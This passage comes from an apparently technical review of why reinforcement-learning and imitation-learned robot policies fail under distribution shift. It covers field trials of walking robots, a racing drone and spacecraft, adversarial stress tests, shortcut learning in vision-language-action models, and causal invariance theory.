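Spot, a four-legged robot that companies use for factory inspections, has far more operating time. In *Starting on the right foot with reinforcement learning*, its manufacturer, Boston Dynamics, describes how it added a learned policy to Spot's existing controller. That controller uses model predictive control, which repeatedly predicts the robot's next movements from a physical model and chooses the best plan. The company trained the policy in more than a million simulations with varied stairs, friction and terrain roughness. A test fleet then ran for over 2,000 hours a week on different floors and in simulated weather. According to the company, Spot now falls less often, even on very slippery surfaces, but the only fall rate it gives, "hundreds of hours" between falls, is for the old controller.

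### A racing drone and two spacecraft

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions over a 75-metre lap with seven gates. A neural network finds the gates in camera images, conventional software helps to estimate the drone's position, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning turns that estimate into flight commands. The researchers trained the policy in simulation, but they also recorded flights on the race track, modelled the errors they found and fine-tuned the policy on them. The races therefore involved much less distribution shift than a new track would have. Swift won 15 of 25 races. It lost four by hitting its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two because it was slower.

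Trials in space have been shorter. On 27 May 2025 the US Naval Research Laboratory tested a learned policy on Astrobee, a 30 cm cube that flies inside the International Space Station using electric fans. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues trained the policy in simulated weightlessness with random goals and, in some runs, random masses (*Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY) International Space Station Astrobee Testing*, 2025). The test lasted about seven minutes and included eight manoeuvres, one of which, a docking attempt, failed. The policy was less accurate than Astrobee's standard controller in simulation and on the ground. The comparison in orbit was weaker because it matched the policy's real flight against an ideal simulation of the standard controller.

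In *LeLaR*, Djebko, Baumann and colleagues (2025) used a learned policy to turn InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite, towards a chosen direction. They trained it entirely in simulation, varying the satellite's orbit and its resistance to rotation (by up to 15% on each axis). A news report, *Orbiting satellite uses AI to reorient itself*, dates the first test in orbit to 30 October. Early tests had to fit into radio passes of about 12 minutes, and a later safety and power rule limited each experiment to 15 minutes. A "safety cage" monitored the satellite and would switch the policy off if its readings passed set limits. Djebko and colleagues describe the policy's performance over repeated manoeuvres as robust.

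### Immediate causes

*CERBERUS* (2022), an account of the competition's earlier rounds, reports that ANYmal could not continue its mission in the Tunnel Circuit after a corrupted terrain map led its conventional controller to take wrong actions. For the Urban Circuit, the team switched to the blind learned policy, which does not use a terrain map.

Miki and colleagues restored the terrain map to the walking robot's controller and found many errors in the map. A reflective metal floor appeared as a trench, snow left the map empty, and overhanging branches looked like tall obstacles. The robot kept walking because they had trained the policy with faulty maps, so it could fall back on sensing the ground through the legs. However, they report that the robot may step off a cliff, because the map has no data for the ground hidden behind the edge and the policy treats the surface as continuing.

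Swift has a similar weakness. Its perception system relies on the track looking as it did during training, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that a change in lighting could make the system fail. No such failure happened in the races.

A position error may also explain the failed docking on the space station. Chapin and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they suspect that the station's movement disrupted the robot's position estimate. Once the error passed a preset threshold, the software switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. A human operator then started a second attempt, which succeeded. But the standard controller depends on the same position estimate, so a larger or longer-lasting error might have disabled it too. The InnoCube trial avoided most of this problem. The satellite tracked its rotation with gyroscopes alone, from an arbitrary starting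 direction, so errors in its absolute orientation did not affect the test.

Unfamiliar contact caused the clearest failure of a robot walking under a learned policy. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022) reports that an ANYmal caught its foot in a railway track during a preliminary run at the final. As the robot tried to push on, its motors demanded too much current and it shut down. Miki and colleagues had trained the policy on slopes, steps and stairs, so a gap that traps a foot was probably new to it. They also list freeing a leg from a narrow hole among the things the policy can't do.

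Two robots got stuck at moving obstacles during the scored run, for which the organisers had added traps such as a mechanism that closed an opening once a robot had stepped in. The human supervisor freed one robot. The other stayed stuck until the end of the run because it was out of radio contact, and only the supervisor could cancel the routine that was making it retrace its path. The fault lay in the engineered navigation software, which the team had not designed for moving obstacles.

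Swift's collisions with opponents belong here too, since the policy has no information about the other drone. Its collisions with gates may be unrelated to distribution shift. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash, but Swift always flies for the fastest expected time, so some of those crashes may result from the objective its designers chose.

These records contain few failures caused by changed hardware, partly because people dealt with the changes before they could cause one. One of ANYmal's shoes came off during the Alpine hike, but someone refitted it, so the trial did not show how well the policy walks without one. On InnoCube, the engineers found before launch that the reaction wheels, which spin to turn the satellite, gave unreliable speed readings below 350 revolutions per minute. They split the policy into one network for the wheels and another for magnetic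 coils that would keep the wheels out of that range. The wheel network then performed well enough by itself in short tests, and they retrained it to work alone. Swift was not trained to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots can often continue if the drone still flies.

Delay contributed to one recorded failure, in the scored run of the DARPA final. The robot began following each path up to half a second after the navigation software published it. At the policy's top speed of 1.2 m/s, a robot covers 60 cm in that time. One ANYmal was about to pass a scaffolding pole on the right when a new path sent it left. This brought it so close to the pole that its sensors could no longer detect it, and the pole disappeared from the map. The next paths went straight through the pole, and the robot was stuck for about 20 seconds. The delay arose in engineered software and caused problems only in combination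 with a gap in perception and a planner that switched between paths.

None of these accounts records a failure from a command outside the trained range. Lee and colleagues concede that their blind policy would walk off a cliff if told to, but the danger there comes from the terrain, since the command is an ordinary one. In the competition, the supervisor's goals went through a planner before reaching the policy, and the team had tuned the planner so cautiously that it would not send a robot up a short flight of stairs. The policy may therefore never have received the commands most likely to make it fail. *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists hazardous commands among the main sources of failure for such robots, and its stress test made the policy of Miki and colleagues fail on flat ground.

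### How far the records can be trusted

These results come from a small amount of operation. The table applies the rule of three to the walking trials. For Swift and Astrobee, which did fail, it gives the equivalent 95% bound from the binomial distribution.

| Trial | Operation | Recorded failures | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANYmal, Urban Circuit | at most 8 robot-hours | 0 controller failures | one every 2.7 hours |
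| ANYmal, Alpine hike | 78 minutes | 0 falls | one every 26 minutes |
| ANYmal, final, scored run | about 104 minutes | 0 falls | one every 35 minutes |
| Swift, races | 25 races | 8 losses by collision | about 50% of races |
| Astrobee, space station | 8 manoeuvres | 1 failed docking | about 47% of manoeuvres |

The true rates may be much lower. Miki and colleagues report no falls in any of their deployments, which took place over several seasons, but nobody can calculate a tighter bound from that without the total hours. The figure of 104 minutes comes from *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge*, which lists each robot's time on the course and the share of that time it was operational. The four robots spent a total of 214 minutes on the course and were idle for about half of that time.

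The definition of failure matters as much as the hours. The claim of 1,700 m without a fall appears to cover only the scored run, because the robots' distances in that run add up to 1,738 m. It leaves out the preliminary run in which the railway track stopped a robot, though that shutdown might not have counted as a fall. The two robots that got stuck in the scored run don't count as falls, but for someone waiting for rescue in a mine, a robot that stops moving is as much of a failure as one that falls.

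Researchers and companies also choose which trials to publish. OODA Loop's *Humanoid robots are learning to fall well*, a commentary on two-legged robots, warns that sharing only the successes creates unrealistic expectations. Boston Dynamics is more open than most about using its failures. Its engineers recreate falls in simulation and add them to the training or test scenarios. This works only for falls that a physics simulator can reproduce, so it may miss failures caused by the simulator's errors. Even at 2,000 hours a week, the test fleet would need about 29 years to collect the 3 million failure-free hours needed to show a rate of one failure per million hours.

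Human help hides some failures and shortens others. During the hike, someone had to refit one of the robot's shoes and change its batteries. At the final, a supervisor chose where the robots searched and could override their software, although the rules barred anyone from touching them during a run.

When a robot combines learned and conventional components, it is hard to tell which of them caused a success or failure. Spot's learned policy works through a model-based controller, which may prevent some of the policy's mistakes. Swift depends on conventional position estimates, and an error there could cause a crash even if the policy responded sensibly to its input. Most of ANYmal's recorded problems in the scored run began in navigation software. Because these records describe whole robots, they can't show how often the learned part would fail by itself.

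None of the accounts mentions an injury, but people had little exposure to the robots in these trials. The competition robots searched a closed underground course, the satellite was in orbit with nobody near it, and Astrobee flew without help from the astronauts. The lack of injuries is therefore weak evidence of how often the robots fail. Accident reports from ordinary workplaces would be more informative, but only if they identified the controller as well as the robot. For example, Spot had walked more than 250,000 km by the time Boston Dynamics announced its learned policy, so it covered nearly all of that distance using the older software.

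The severity of failures may also change as the robots improve. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) describes a robot that briefly reaches 6 m/s as it drops from obstacles outdoors, five times the top speed of the policy that climbed the Alpine trail. A robot of the same mass would have 25 times the kinetic energy at that speed, so the lack of harm at walking pace is weak evidence about how much harm a collision at the higher speed would cause.

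## Failures found by controlled stress tests

Field records rarely isolate the cause of a failure, because several conditions tend to change at once. In a controlled stress test, testers change chosen conditions and keep the rest fixed, so they can establish whether a change causes failures and how large it has to be to do so.

### A search for harmful pushes

Shi and colleagues ran such tests on ANYmal, the four-legged robot used in the field trials. They began with a deliberately simple walking policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that sensed only the current state of the robot's own body. In simulation, they told the robot to walk forward on flat ground at 0.4 m/s while they pushed its body with forces of up to 100 N along each horizontal axis.

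Four standard tests came first, and none made the robot fall in 1,000 trials. One applied a constant random push, and another changed the push at random every two seconds. A third applied pushes of maximum strength in random directions, and the last gave the robot a single shove lasting 0.2 seconds.

The researchers then trained a second policy, called an adversary, to choose the pushes. The adversary receives the same observations as the walking policy and picks a new force at every control step. Its reward at each step is

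$$r_t = -\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}} + r_t^{\text{aux}}$$

The first term deducts a point from the adversary for every step the robot stays up. The second gives it smaller rewards for tilting the body, shaking it or overloading the joints, so it can improve before it causes its first fall. The trained adversary toppled the robot every time, using forces within the same 100 N limits.

By the rule of three, 1,000 trials without a fall put the chance of a fall below about 0.3% per trial. This bound applies to pushes drawn as in the standard tests, but not to pushes timed to the robot's posture. If a fall requires ten pushes in a row, each in the right one of four directions, random pushes will produce that sequence about once in a million attempts, so 1,000 trials would probably pass without a fall. The adversary observes the robot's posture and can produce the sequence on demand.

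The standard tests estimated average performance, while the adversary searched for the worst case. Its 100% success rate shows that some sequences of ordinary forces make the robot fall, but it doesn't predict how often the robot would fall in a warehouse.

The adversary's objective also affects which failures a test finds. When Shi and colleagues rewarded the adversary only for lowering the walking policy's return, it failed to make the robot fall. Most of that return depends on factors such as keeping to the commanded speed, so the adversary learned to make the robot walk badly. A safety test based on return can therefore miss falls.

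People were not much better than random pushes at finding these failures. The researchers asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to topple the simple policy in simulation, using joysticks to push the robot and to alter its sideways and turning commands. Each had five minutes, for a total of more than eight hours, and only three succeeded. Against these three, the robot survived for between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers limited the adversary to five changes a second and gave it no joint data, and the robot still lasted only 1.4 seconds against it. Seeing a robot recover from pushes by hand therefore gives an engineer some evidence of robustness, but less than it seems to.

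Domain randomisation reduced the problem but didn't remove it. A similar policy trained with random forces of up to 100 N withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but an adversary limited to 100 N could still topple the robot. Each force was within the training range, but random sampling almost never produces the harmful sequence. In simulation, the same kind of search also toppled a different robot that used model predictive control, so the weakness isn't limited to learned policies.

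### Three degrees of error

The second target was the policy of Miki and colleagues, which had no recorded falls on the Alpine trail or the underground course of the DARPA final. Shi and colleagues let their adversary change the commanded speeds (up to 0.5 m/s forwards or sideways and 0.5 rad/s in turning), the robot's estimate of its own orientation, and small forces on its feet (up to 15 N). To keep the attack realistic, they limited each value's change to a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds.

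The researchers left the forces out of the test on the physical robot because they could not reproduce them accurately. They fed the robot the adversary's commands and false orientation readings as it walked on flat ground. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance in both simulation and reality, and the researchers triggered a stop just before the physical robot hit the floor. When they scaled the errors down to 2°, it stayed upright in both.

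The researchers compared the robot's orientation estimator with a motion-capture system on a flat indoor floor and found peak errors of almost 3°. These errors tend to grow on uneven or slippery ground and when something pushes the robot. So the policy was working very close to an error that could topple it, even on a floor where people would expect it to be safe.

These tests may overstate the risk in ordinary use, because an estimator's errors aren't timed for the worst possible moment, as the adversary's are, and ordinary operators rarely move the joystick in just the wrong way. The tests could also miss failures. The 2° result came from scaling down an attack that worked at 3°, and a new search limited to 2° from the start might have found a different sequence that worked, so 2° is not a proven safe limit.

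Within these limits, an adversary could topple the robot when it controlled any two of the commands, orientation errors and forces, or all three, but not when it controlled only one. The policy would therefore have passed a test programme that varied one of these conditions at a time. The robot that got stuck at a scaffolding pole in the DARPA final had also met several problems at once.

The researchers then retrained the policy in simulation, replacing the random disturbances with the adversary's in 5% of cases. New adversaries trained against the retrained policy could not topple it in simulation or on the robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The retrained policy also stayed upright on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost its balance. Retraining changed the policy's accuracy in following speed commands by less than 0.01 m/s on four types of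 terrain. However, the search is not guaranteed to find every weakness, so a failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a successful attack is of a flaw.

All of this measures robustness. The experiments didn't compare causal with non-causal policies, and the retraining was ordinary reinforcement learning on harder cases.

### The same robot, built twice

A much milder change can also reduce performance. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a small robot that plays old video games by moving a real joystick while a camera watches the screen. The policy learns by reinforcement learning directly on the robot, without a simulator, so there is no gap between simulation and reality.

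The team trained policies on six games for six hours each, then tested each policy on its original robot and on a second robot and joystick built to the same design. The policies did measurably worse on the second robot in all six games. If the two setups were equivalent and the games independent, this would happen by chance once in 64 experiments.

The loss was largest in games that need precise timing. In Pong, the policy moved the paddle the right way but kept missing the ball by a small margin. The robot's motors turn only about 7 to 12 degrees to push the joystick from the centre to a direction, so a slight difference in assembly could have caused the misses by changing when a switch closes. The experiment can't show whether this happened, because the robot and the joystick changed together.

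In two of the games, the team let the policy keep learning after the swap, and its performance improved. Javed and colleagues take this as a reason for robots to adapt while in use. In a safety-critical robot, this raises safety concerns because testing has to start over after every update and the policy makes its mistakes on the real machine. The experiment also tested only policies trained on one body, so it doesn't show how a policy would perform after training on many slightly different ones.

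### Causal confusion

The robots in these experiments had no misleading cue to follow, but other failures occur because a policy has learned to respond to one. Most of the controlled evidence for such failures comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns from recorded demonstrations to predict what an expert would do.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a car. A camera records the road and also the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A network trained on these recordings can learn to brake when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, but it predicts the driver's next action very well.

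A hypothetical example shows why ordinary validation misses this failure. Suppose the driver starts or stops braking in 2% of video frames. A policy that copies the brake light then agrees with the driver in 98% of frames, including frames held back for testing. But if that policy starts driving with the light off, it will never brake, because the light only comes on after braking. The policy's own actions now determine what it observes, so the correlation in the recordings no longer helps it decide when to brake.

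The experiments reproduced this in simulated control tasks and Atari games. Each task had two versions, and only one included the expert's previous action in the policy's observations. Policies trained on either version predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But those that saw the previous action needed far more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, they predicted expert actions more accurately than the others but scored worse in the game.

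For a more realistic case, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study of driving in a detailed video game:

| Policy's input | Prediction error (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead images and the car's past positions | 0.83 | 145 | 2.9 | 6.5 |
| Overhead images only | 0.99 | 269 | 1.3 | 3.4 |

The policy with a memory of its past path predicted the expert's behavior more accurately but drove worse. Collision counts varied widely between runs, and the earlier study did not attribute the result to causal confusion, so the result is consistent with that explanation but does not test it.

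Reinforcement learning gives some protection against this mistake. A policy that waits for the brake light will crash during training and score badly, so the algorithm will move away from it. De Haan and colleagues' remedy also relies on scoring policies by running them. They train one network to act on any subset of its inputs, run different subsets in the environment and keep the subset that earns the highest total reward. In two simulated control tasks, this identified the true causes within a few dozen trial runs. An existing non-causal method that also learns from its own trial runs did as well on one of the tasks, after about 1,500 runs. The trial runs seem to account for much of both methods' success.

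However, trial and error can't expose a cue as spurious if it stays reliable throughout training, like the colour of the blocks in the earlier example. *Spurious Tool Use (2026)* gives recent evidence of this from outside robotics. It used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents to answer factual questions by searching the web and mathematical ones by running code. In training, the factual questions always came with a particular text marker. When researchers added the marker to a mathematical question, the agent searched the web. The agents learned this shortcut even though they were trained on rewards for their own actions.

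### Shortcuts in general-purpose robot policies

The largest body of recent work concerns vision-language-action models, general-purpose policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. The models discussed here learned their tasks by imitation. Researchers call these models' reliance on irrelevant features "shortcut learning".

*Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes from many laboratories. In a simulated scene, each policy was told to put a spoon on a towel, but all three tried to pick up a Coke can. Both tasks were in the training data, but they came from different laboratories, whose scenes look different. The policies had apparently learned to recognise the laboratory and ignore the instruction.

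They explain this through the structure of the data. Let $u$ stand for what matters to the task, such as the object and the instruction, and $v$ for what doesn't, such as the camera's viewpoint. If two collections of equal size share no values of either, and $u$ and $v$ are independent within each collection, then the correlation between them is

$$\overline{I}(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)} = \frac{4}{C+4}$$

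$I$ is the mutual information between the two variables and $H$ is the entropy of a variable, both in bits, and $C$ is the total entropy within the two collections. When each collection has one task and one viewpoint, $C = 0$ and the correlation is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the task. When each has four equally common tasks and four viewpoints, $C = 8$ and the correlation falls to 1/3.

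That fall is partly an effect of the measure. In both cases, the viewpoint still identifies which collection an episode came from, which is one bit of information, and only the total variety has grown. The collections have to overlap for the cue to become unreliable. The simulation results of Xing and colleagues partly support this. More variety within collections and less distance between them generally reduced reliance on the shortcut. But when the researchers raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten while tying each viewpoint to a single task, one policy's success on new pairings dropped to zero.

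They also created the problem on a physical arm by fine-tuning π0, a widely used general-purpose policy, on one task filmed from one camera and a second task filmed from another. When they swapped the cameras, the arm completed the requested task only 20% of the time and often did the other task instead. Adding demonstrations of a third object from both viewpoints stopped this, which supports their diagnosis.

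Relying on a misleading visual cue can lead a robot to do damage. In *CUPID (2025)*, a robot arm trained by imitation had to take a book from a pile or a row, pulling it out horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. Both movements were equally common in the demonstrations, but each usually appeared with a different background colour. The arm succeeded in 44% of trials against the white background, which had usually appeared with horizontal pulls. It often pulled horizontally when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall.

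Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, improved these tests by counting how often a policy follows the cue separately from how often it fails. They trained policies on two tasks, each with its own visual cue, then tested them with the cue from one task and the instruction from the other. In the viewpoint test, they counted a shortcut if the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong object. In the table below, SmolVLA and SmolVLA-V1 share a design but use different versions of the underlying vision-language network. The last column is the remainder.

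| Test and cue | Policy | Success, familiar pairing | Success, crossed pairing | Followed the cue | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, viewpoint | π0 | 70% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Simulation, viewpoint | SmolVLA | 62% | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| Simulation, viewpoint | SmolVLA-V1 | 37% | 4% | 45% | 51% |
| Simulation, background | π0 | 94% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Simulation, background | SmolVLA | 98% | 5% | 0% | 95% |
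| Simulation, background | SmolVLA-V1 | 90% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Real arms, cup colour | SmolVLA | 95% | 77.5% | 0% | 22.5% |
| Real arms, cup colour | SmolVLA-V1 | 95% | 57.5% | 17.5% | 25% |
| Real arms, colour and background | SmolVLA | 100% | 47.5% | 27.5% | 25% |
| Real arms, colour and background | SmolVLA-V1 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The results on real arms come from a single trained copy of each policy and 40 crossed trials, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large differences are informative. The same demonstrations produced one policy that always followed the background and another that never did, so the data alone can't explain the behaviour. Gerigk and colleagues traced part of the difference to the networks' later layers. Visual cues shifted the internal representation towards the wrong task early on, and only some networks used the instruction to correct it.

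How much of this applies to policies trained by reinforcement learning depends on how their designers set up training. Following the background earns no extra reward if the simulator draws viewpoint, background and task independently, but if it always pairs them, training will reward the shortcut just as imitation does. Walking policies also have fewer irrelevant inputs, since they mostly receive joint angles and body motion instead of pictures and text. The rates in the table therefore shouldn't be applied to them, though the same mechanism can be.

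### Wrong cues and unfamiliar values

A policy can succeed less often under new conditions because it relied on a cue that is no longer informative, or because it used the right variables but met values it had never trained on. These two causes are easy to confuse and need different remedies.

Shi and colleagues provide a clear example of failure caused by unfamiliar values. They trained a walking policy with pushes only from the front and the back, within 45° of the robot's direction of travel. The policy was vulnerable to pushes from the side because its training had not included them. It had not learned a false clue, since a policy should respond to the motion of the body. Retraining on pushes in one sideways direction fixed the problem in that direction, but the robot remained vulnerable in the other until the researchers retrained it again.

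The book-pulling arm failed for the opposite reason. Every book and background in its tests resembled ones in its demonstrations, and only the pairing was new. Many more demonstrations with the same skewed pairings would not have helped.

Researchers sometimes attribute failures to spurious correlations too readily. *Policy Contrastive Decoding for Robotic Foundation Models (2025)* reports that altering image brightness cut the success rates of two general-purpose policies by 48% and 75%, and attributes this to spurious features. That may be correct, but if the new brightness lay outside the training range, the policies could have attended to the right objects and failed to recognise them.

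A policy may fail because it relies on the wrong cue or because it meets unfamiliar values, and controlled tests can help distinguish the two. To check for a wrong cue, a tester keeps every variable within its familiar range but breaks the pairing between colour and weight, for instance by using a block of a known weight in the "wrong" colour. A policy that relies on colour will push with the force that suits the colour, not the weight. To check for unfamiliar values, the tester keeps the pairing and moves one relevant variable out of range, for instance by using a solid red block twice as heavy as any in training. Even a policy that ignores colour and reads the force sensor may push too gently, because it has never learned how hard to push such a block.

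In simulation, SmolVLA did badly on crossed pairings of viewpoint and instruction, but it never performed the task that the cue suggested. Each viewpoint and instruction was familiar, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain the failures. A training method that made the cue less useful raised SmolVLA's success considerably, which suggests that the cue had been interfering with its movements without determining which task it attempted. A cue may therefore still affect a policy that rarely follows it.

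The missed balls in Pong look more like a failure caused by unfamiliar values. The paddle moved the right way, so the policy was probably tracking the ball, but it had learned only the joystick response of its first body. Knowing which variables cause which would not have given the policy the new joystick's response time. The policy would have needed to measure that delay or to have trained with a range of delays.

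## What causal theory promises under distribution shift

The main argument for building robot policies on causal models is that most shifts change only part of a system, so a policy that relies only on the unchanged parts should work as well after the shift as before it.

### The invariance argument

A causal model breaks the joint probability of all its variables into one factor per variable:

$$P(v_1, \dots, v_n) = \prod_i P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

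Each factor describes how a variable responds to its direct causes, $pa_i$. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, treat a distribution shift as an intervention, $\sigma$, that replaces some factors and leaves the others alone:

$$P(v; \sigma) = \prod_{i \in \sigma} P'(v_i \mid pa_i^*) \prod_{i \notin \sigma} P(v_i \mid pa_i)$$

The prime marks a new mechanism and the asterisk a possibly new set of causes. For any variable $Y$ whose own mechanism the shift leaves alone, it follows that

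$$P(Y \mid pa_Y; \sigma) = P(Y \mid pa_Y)$$

A rule that predicts $Y$ from all its direct causes therefore remains as accurate as before for every combination of their values. Its average accuracy can still change, because the shift may make combinations for which $Y$ is harder to predict more common.

The argument assumes that the graph is correct, that it includes every common cause of its variables, and that the shift is an intervention on them. Richens and Everitt mention shifts that don't fit this description, such as selection effects and changes to the set of variables. If a warehouse starts sending the robot only the blocks that another machine has dropped, new correlations can appear among the blocks even though no mechanism has changed.

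The argument in its simplest form doesn't apply to the block-pushing robot, because the robot never observes weight. Its force reading is an effect of weight, not a cause. The sensor's error rate for each weight stays constant when the mix of blocks changes. That rate is 20% for both heavy and light blocks, so a policy that follows the sensor succeeds 80% of the time whatever the mix. If the sensor misread 10% of heavy blocks and 30% of light ones, the policy's success rate could range from 70% to 90%, depending on the mix.

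### What invariance costs

In training, a block's colour matches its weight 90% of the time. Suppose the robot meets a red block, which suggests a heavy one, and its sensor reads "light". The odds that the block is heavy are

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.08} = 2.25$$

or a probability of about 69%. The robot should push hard. The same holds for any disagreement between the two clues, so the best policy in training follows colour and ignores the sensor.

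| Paint on the new blocks | Policy that follows colour | Policy that follows the sensor |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 90% | 80% |
| Random | 50% | 80% |
| Colours reversed | 10% | 80% |

If a reversal has probability $s$ and the paint otherwise stays as in training, the colour policy succeeds on average with probability

$$0.9(1-s) + 0.1s = 0.9 - 0.8s$$

The sensor policy does better once $s$ exceeds 0.125. If the alternative is random paint, the probability of a shift has to exceed 0.25.

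The sensor policy performs ten percentage points worse than the other policy in training conditions, but its invariance protects it against a change in the paint. It therefore has the worse average performance when changes are rare, but the better worst-case performance whenever a reversal is possible. Neither policy is safe in absolute terms, since a 20% failure rate would be unacceptable in any task where failure can injure someone.

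A policy can also keep its accuracy but no longer be the best choice. If 95% of the new blocks are light, a robot that always pushes gently succeeds 95% of the time, while the sensor policy still succeeds 80% of the time.

Designers don't have to choose between trusting a clue fully and discarding it. Suppose a supplier paints heavier blocks a darker grey, so that the shade gives a numerical estimate of weight with an error variance of 1. The force sensor's estimate has an error variance of 4, and the errors are independent. The robot takes a weighted average, with a share $a$ for the shade. If a new batch of paint shifts the shade's estimate by an amount whose square is $D$, the mean squared error is

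$$a^2(1 + D) + 4(1-a)^2$$

which is smallest at $a = 4/(5 + D)$.

| Share given to shade | Error with no shift | Error with $D = 3$ | Error with $D = 96$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.7 | 62.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 | 25.3 |
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With a moderate shift, the even split beats both the rule that is best in training and the one that ignores the shade.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in their 2021 paper *Anchor regression*. Their method uses an "anchor", a variable that records an outside source of variation, such as the batch a block came from. If $r$ is the prediction error and $r_A$ the part of it that the anchor predicts, the method minimises

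$$\mathbb{E}\left[(r - r_A)^2\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[r_A^2\right]$$

Setting $\gamma$ to 1 gives ordinary least squares. In a linear system, a larger $\gamma$ minimizes the worst-case error over shifts in the directions that the anchor produced in training, with up to $\gamma$ times their variance. As $\gamma$ grows without bound, the predictor approaches full invariance to those shifts. For bounded shifts, a predictor that still makes some use of the unstable clue does better than a fully invariant one.

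### Robust agents and causal models

Richens and Everitt proved that, under certain conditions, an agent can't be robust without a causal model. In their setting, an agent makes a decision and receives a utility that depends on the decision and the environment. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls short of the best possible.

The shifts are "local interventions", each of which changes a variable by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, for instance by making every block heavy or by swapping red and blue. A mixture applies several interventions with stated probabilities. The theorem concerns an agent that is told which mixture applies and has low regret under every mixture of interventions on any variable in the environment. Being told the mixture makes the task easier, so an agent that isn't told about the shift needs at least the same knowledge to achieve low regret.

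The result also requires that the decision not affect the environmental variables that determine the utility. A single push meets this condition because it doesn't change the block's weight. There must also be no single policy that is optimal under every shift, because an agent with such a policy could ignore its surroundings. The result excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable affects the spread of the outcomes but not their average.

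An observer who knows the utility function could use an optimal agent of this kind to work out the whole causal graph, and its probabilities, over the variables that influence the utility, including those the agent can't observe. If the agent is only nearly optimal, weak causal links may be missing and the recovered probabilities contain errors, which grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. A post on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, explains the intuition. To control an outcome despite disturbances, an agent must account for how the outcome's direct causes affect it, how their causes affect them, and so on back through the system.

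The proof works by finding the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Ceriscioli and Mohan, in *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, a 2025 workshop paper, work through a small example that carries over to the blocks. Suppose that a careless supplier makes only 70% of its hollow blocks light, and that an observer wants to find this figure from the agent's behaviour alone. The observer tells the agent that the next block is a hollow one with probability $q$, and otherwise one that someone has filled with lead. The agent gets no other information. A gentle push succeeds with probability $0.7q$ and a hard push with probability $1 - 0.7q$. The agent therefore pushes hard when $q$ is small, pushes gently when $q$ is large, and switches where the two are equal:

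$$0.7q = 1 - 0.7q \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; q = \frac{5}{7}$$

The observer sees the switch at 5/7 and uses it to calculate the 70% figure. If a similar test shows that only 10% of solid blocks are light, type must affect weight, so the graph must include an arrow from type to weight. The full proof repeats this procedure for one probability at a time, holding the other variables fixed. It starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works backwards.

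Most robot tasks break the condition on decisions, because a robot's actions change the situation it faces next. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), a workshop paper, extends the result to such tasks and gives the example of an industrial robot that moves about, handles tools and transforms products. The extended result requires the observer to know certain things in advance, including which variables the decision affects directly and how. It also requires an optimal agent, and the paper leaves the nearly optimal case for later work.

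For tasks that unfold over time, the workshop paper analyses two consecutive steps and treats the earlier action as one more random variable. The resulting graph holds for every step only if the dynamics stay constant. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of an irrigation system studied on two rainy days. The soil is already wet, so the analysis would find that irrigation has no effect on moisture, which is false in the dry season. The procedure would also be slow on a real robot, because one term in its running time quadruples with each additional binary variable.

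The theorem shows that robustness requires causal knowledge. None of this shows that adding a causal module makes a robot robust. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, but it assumes knowledge of the shift and an approximately correct model of every relevant variable, so it gives no guarantee for a module with a wrong graph.

A robust policy also doesn't need a separate causal component. Richens and Everitt call the policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that an observer could extract a causal model from the policy's responses. This applies however the agent was trained. If domain randomisation produced a policy with low regret under every local intervention, that policy would encode a causal model just as much as one with an explicit graph.

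The theorem also assumes far more robustness than any real robot is known to have. The walking policy that completed the Alpine hike lost its balance when an adversary combined ordinary commands with orientation errors of 3°. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned less of the causal structure, so a policy that tolerates a particular range of floors and loads may need only a small part of it. They also warn that an agent rewarded across many environments has a reason to learn a causal model but can't learn one if its training data leave the causes ambiguous.

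### Planning with beliefs about the shift

The sensor policy handles a change of paint by never using colour. A robot that could work out what had changed might do better. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026) developed a framework for this in *Planning Under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the standard model of an agent that acts over time without observing the whole state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation.

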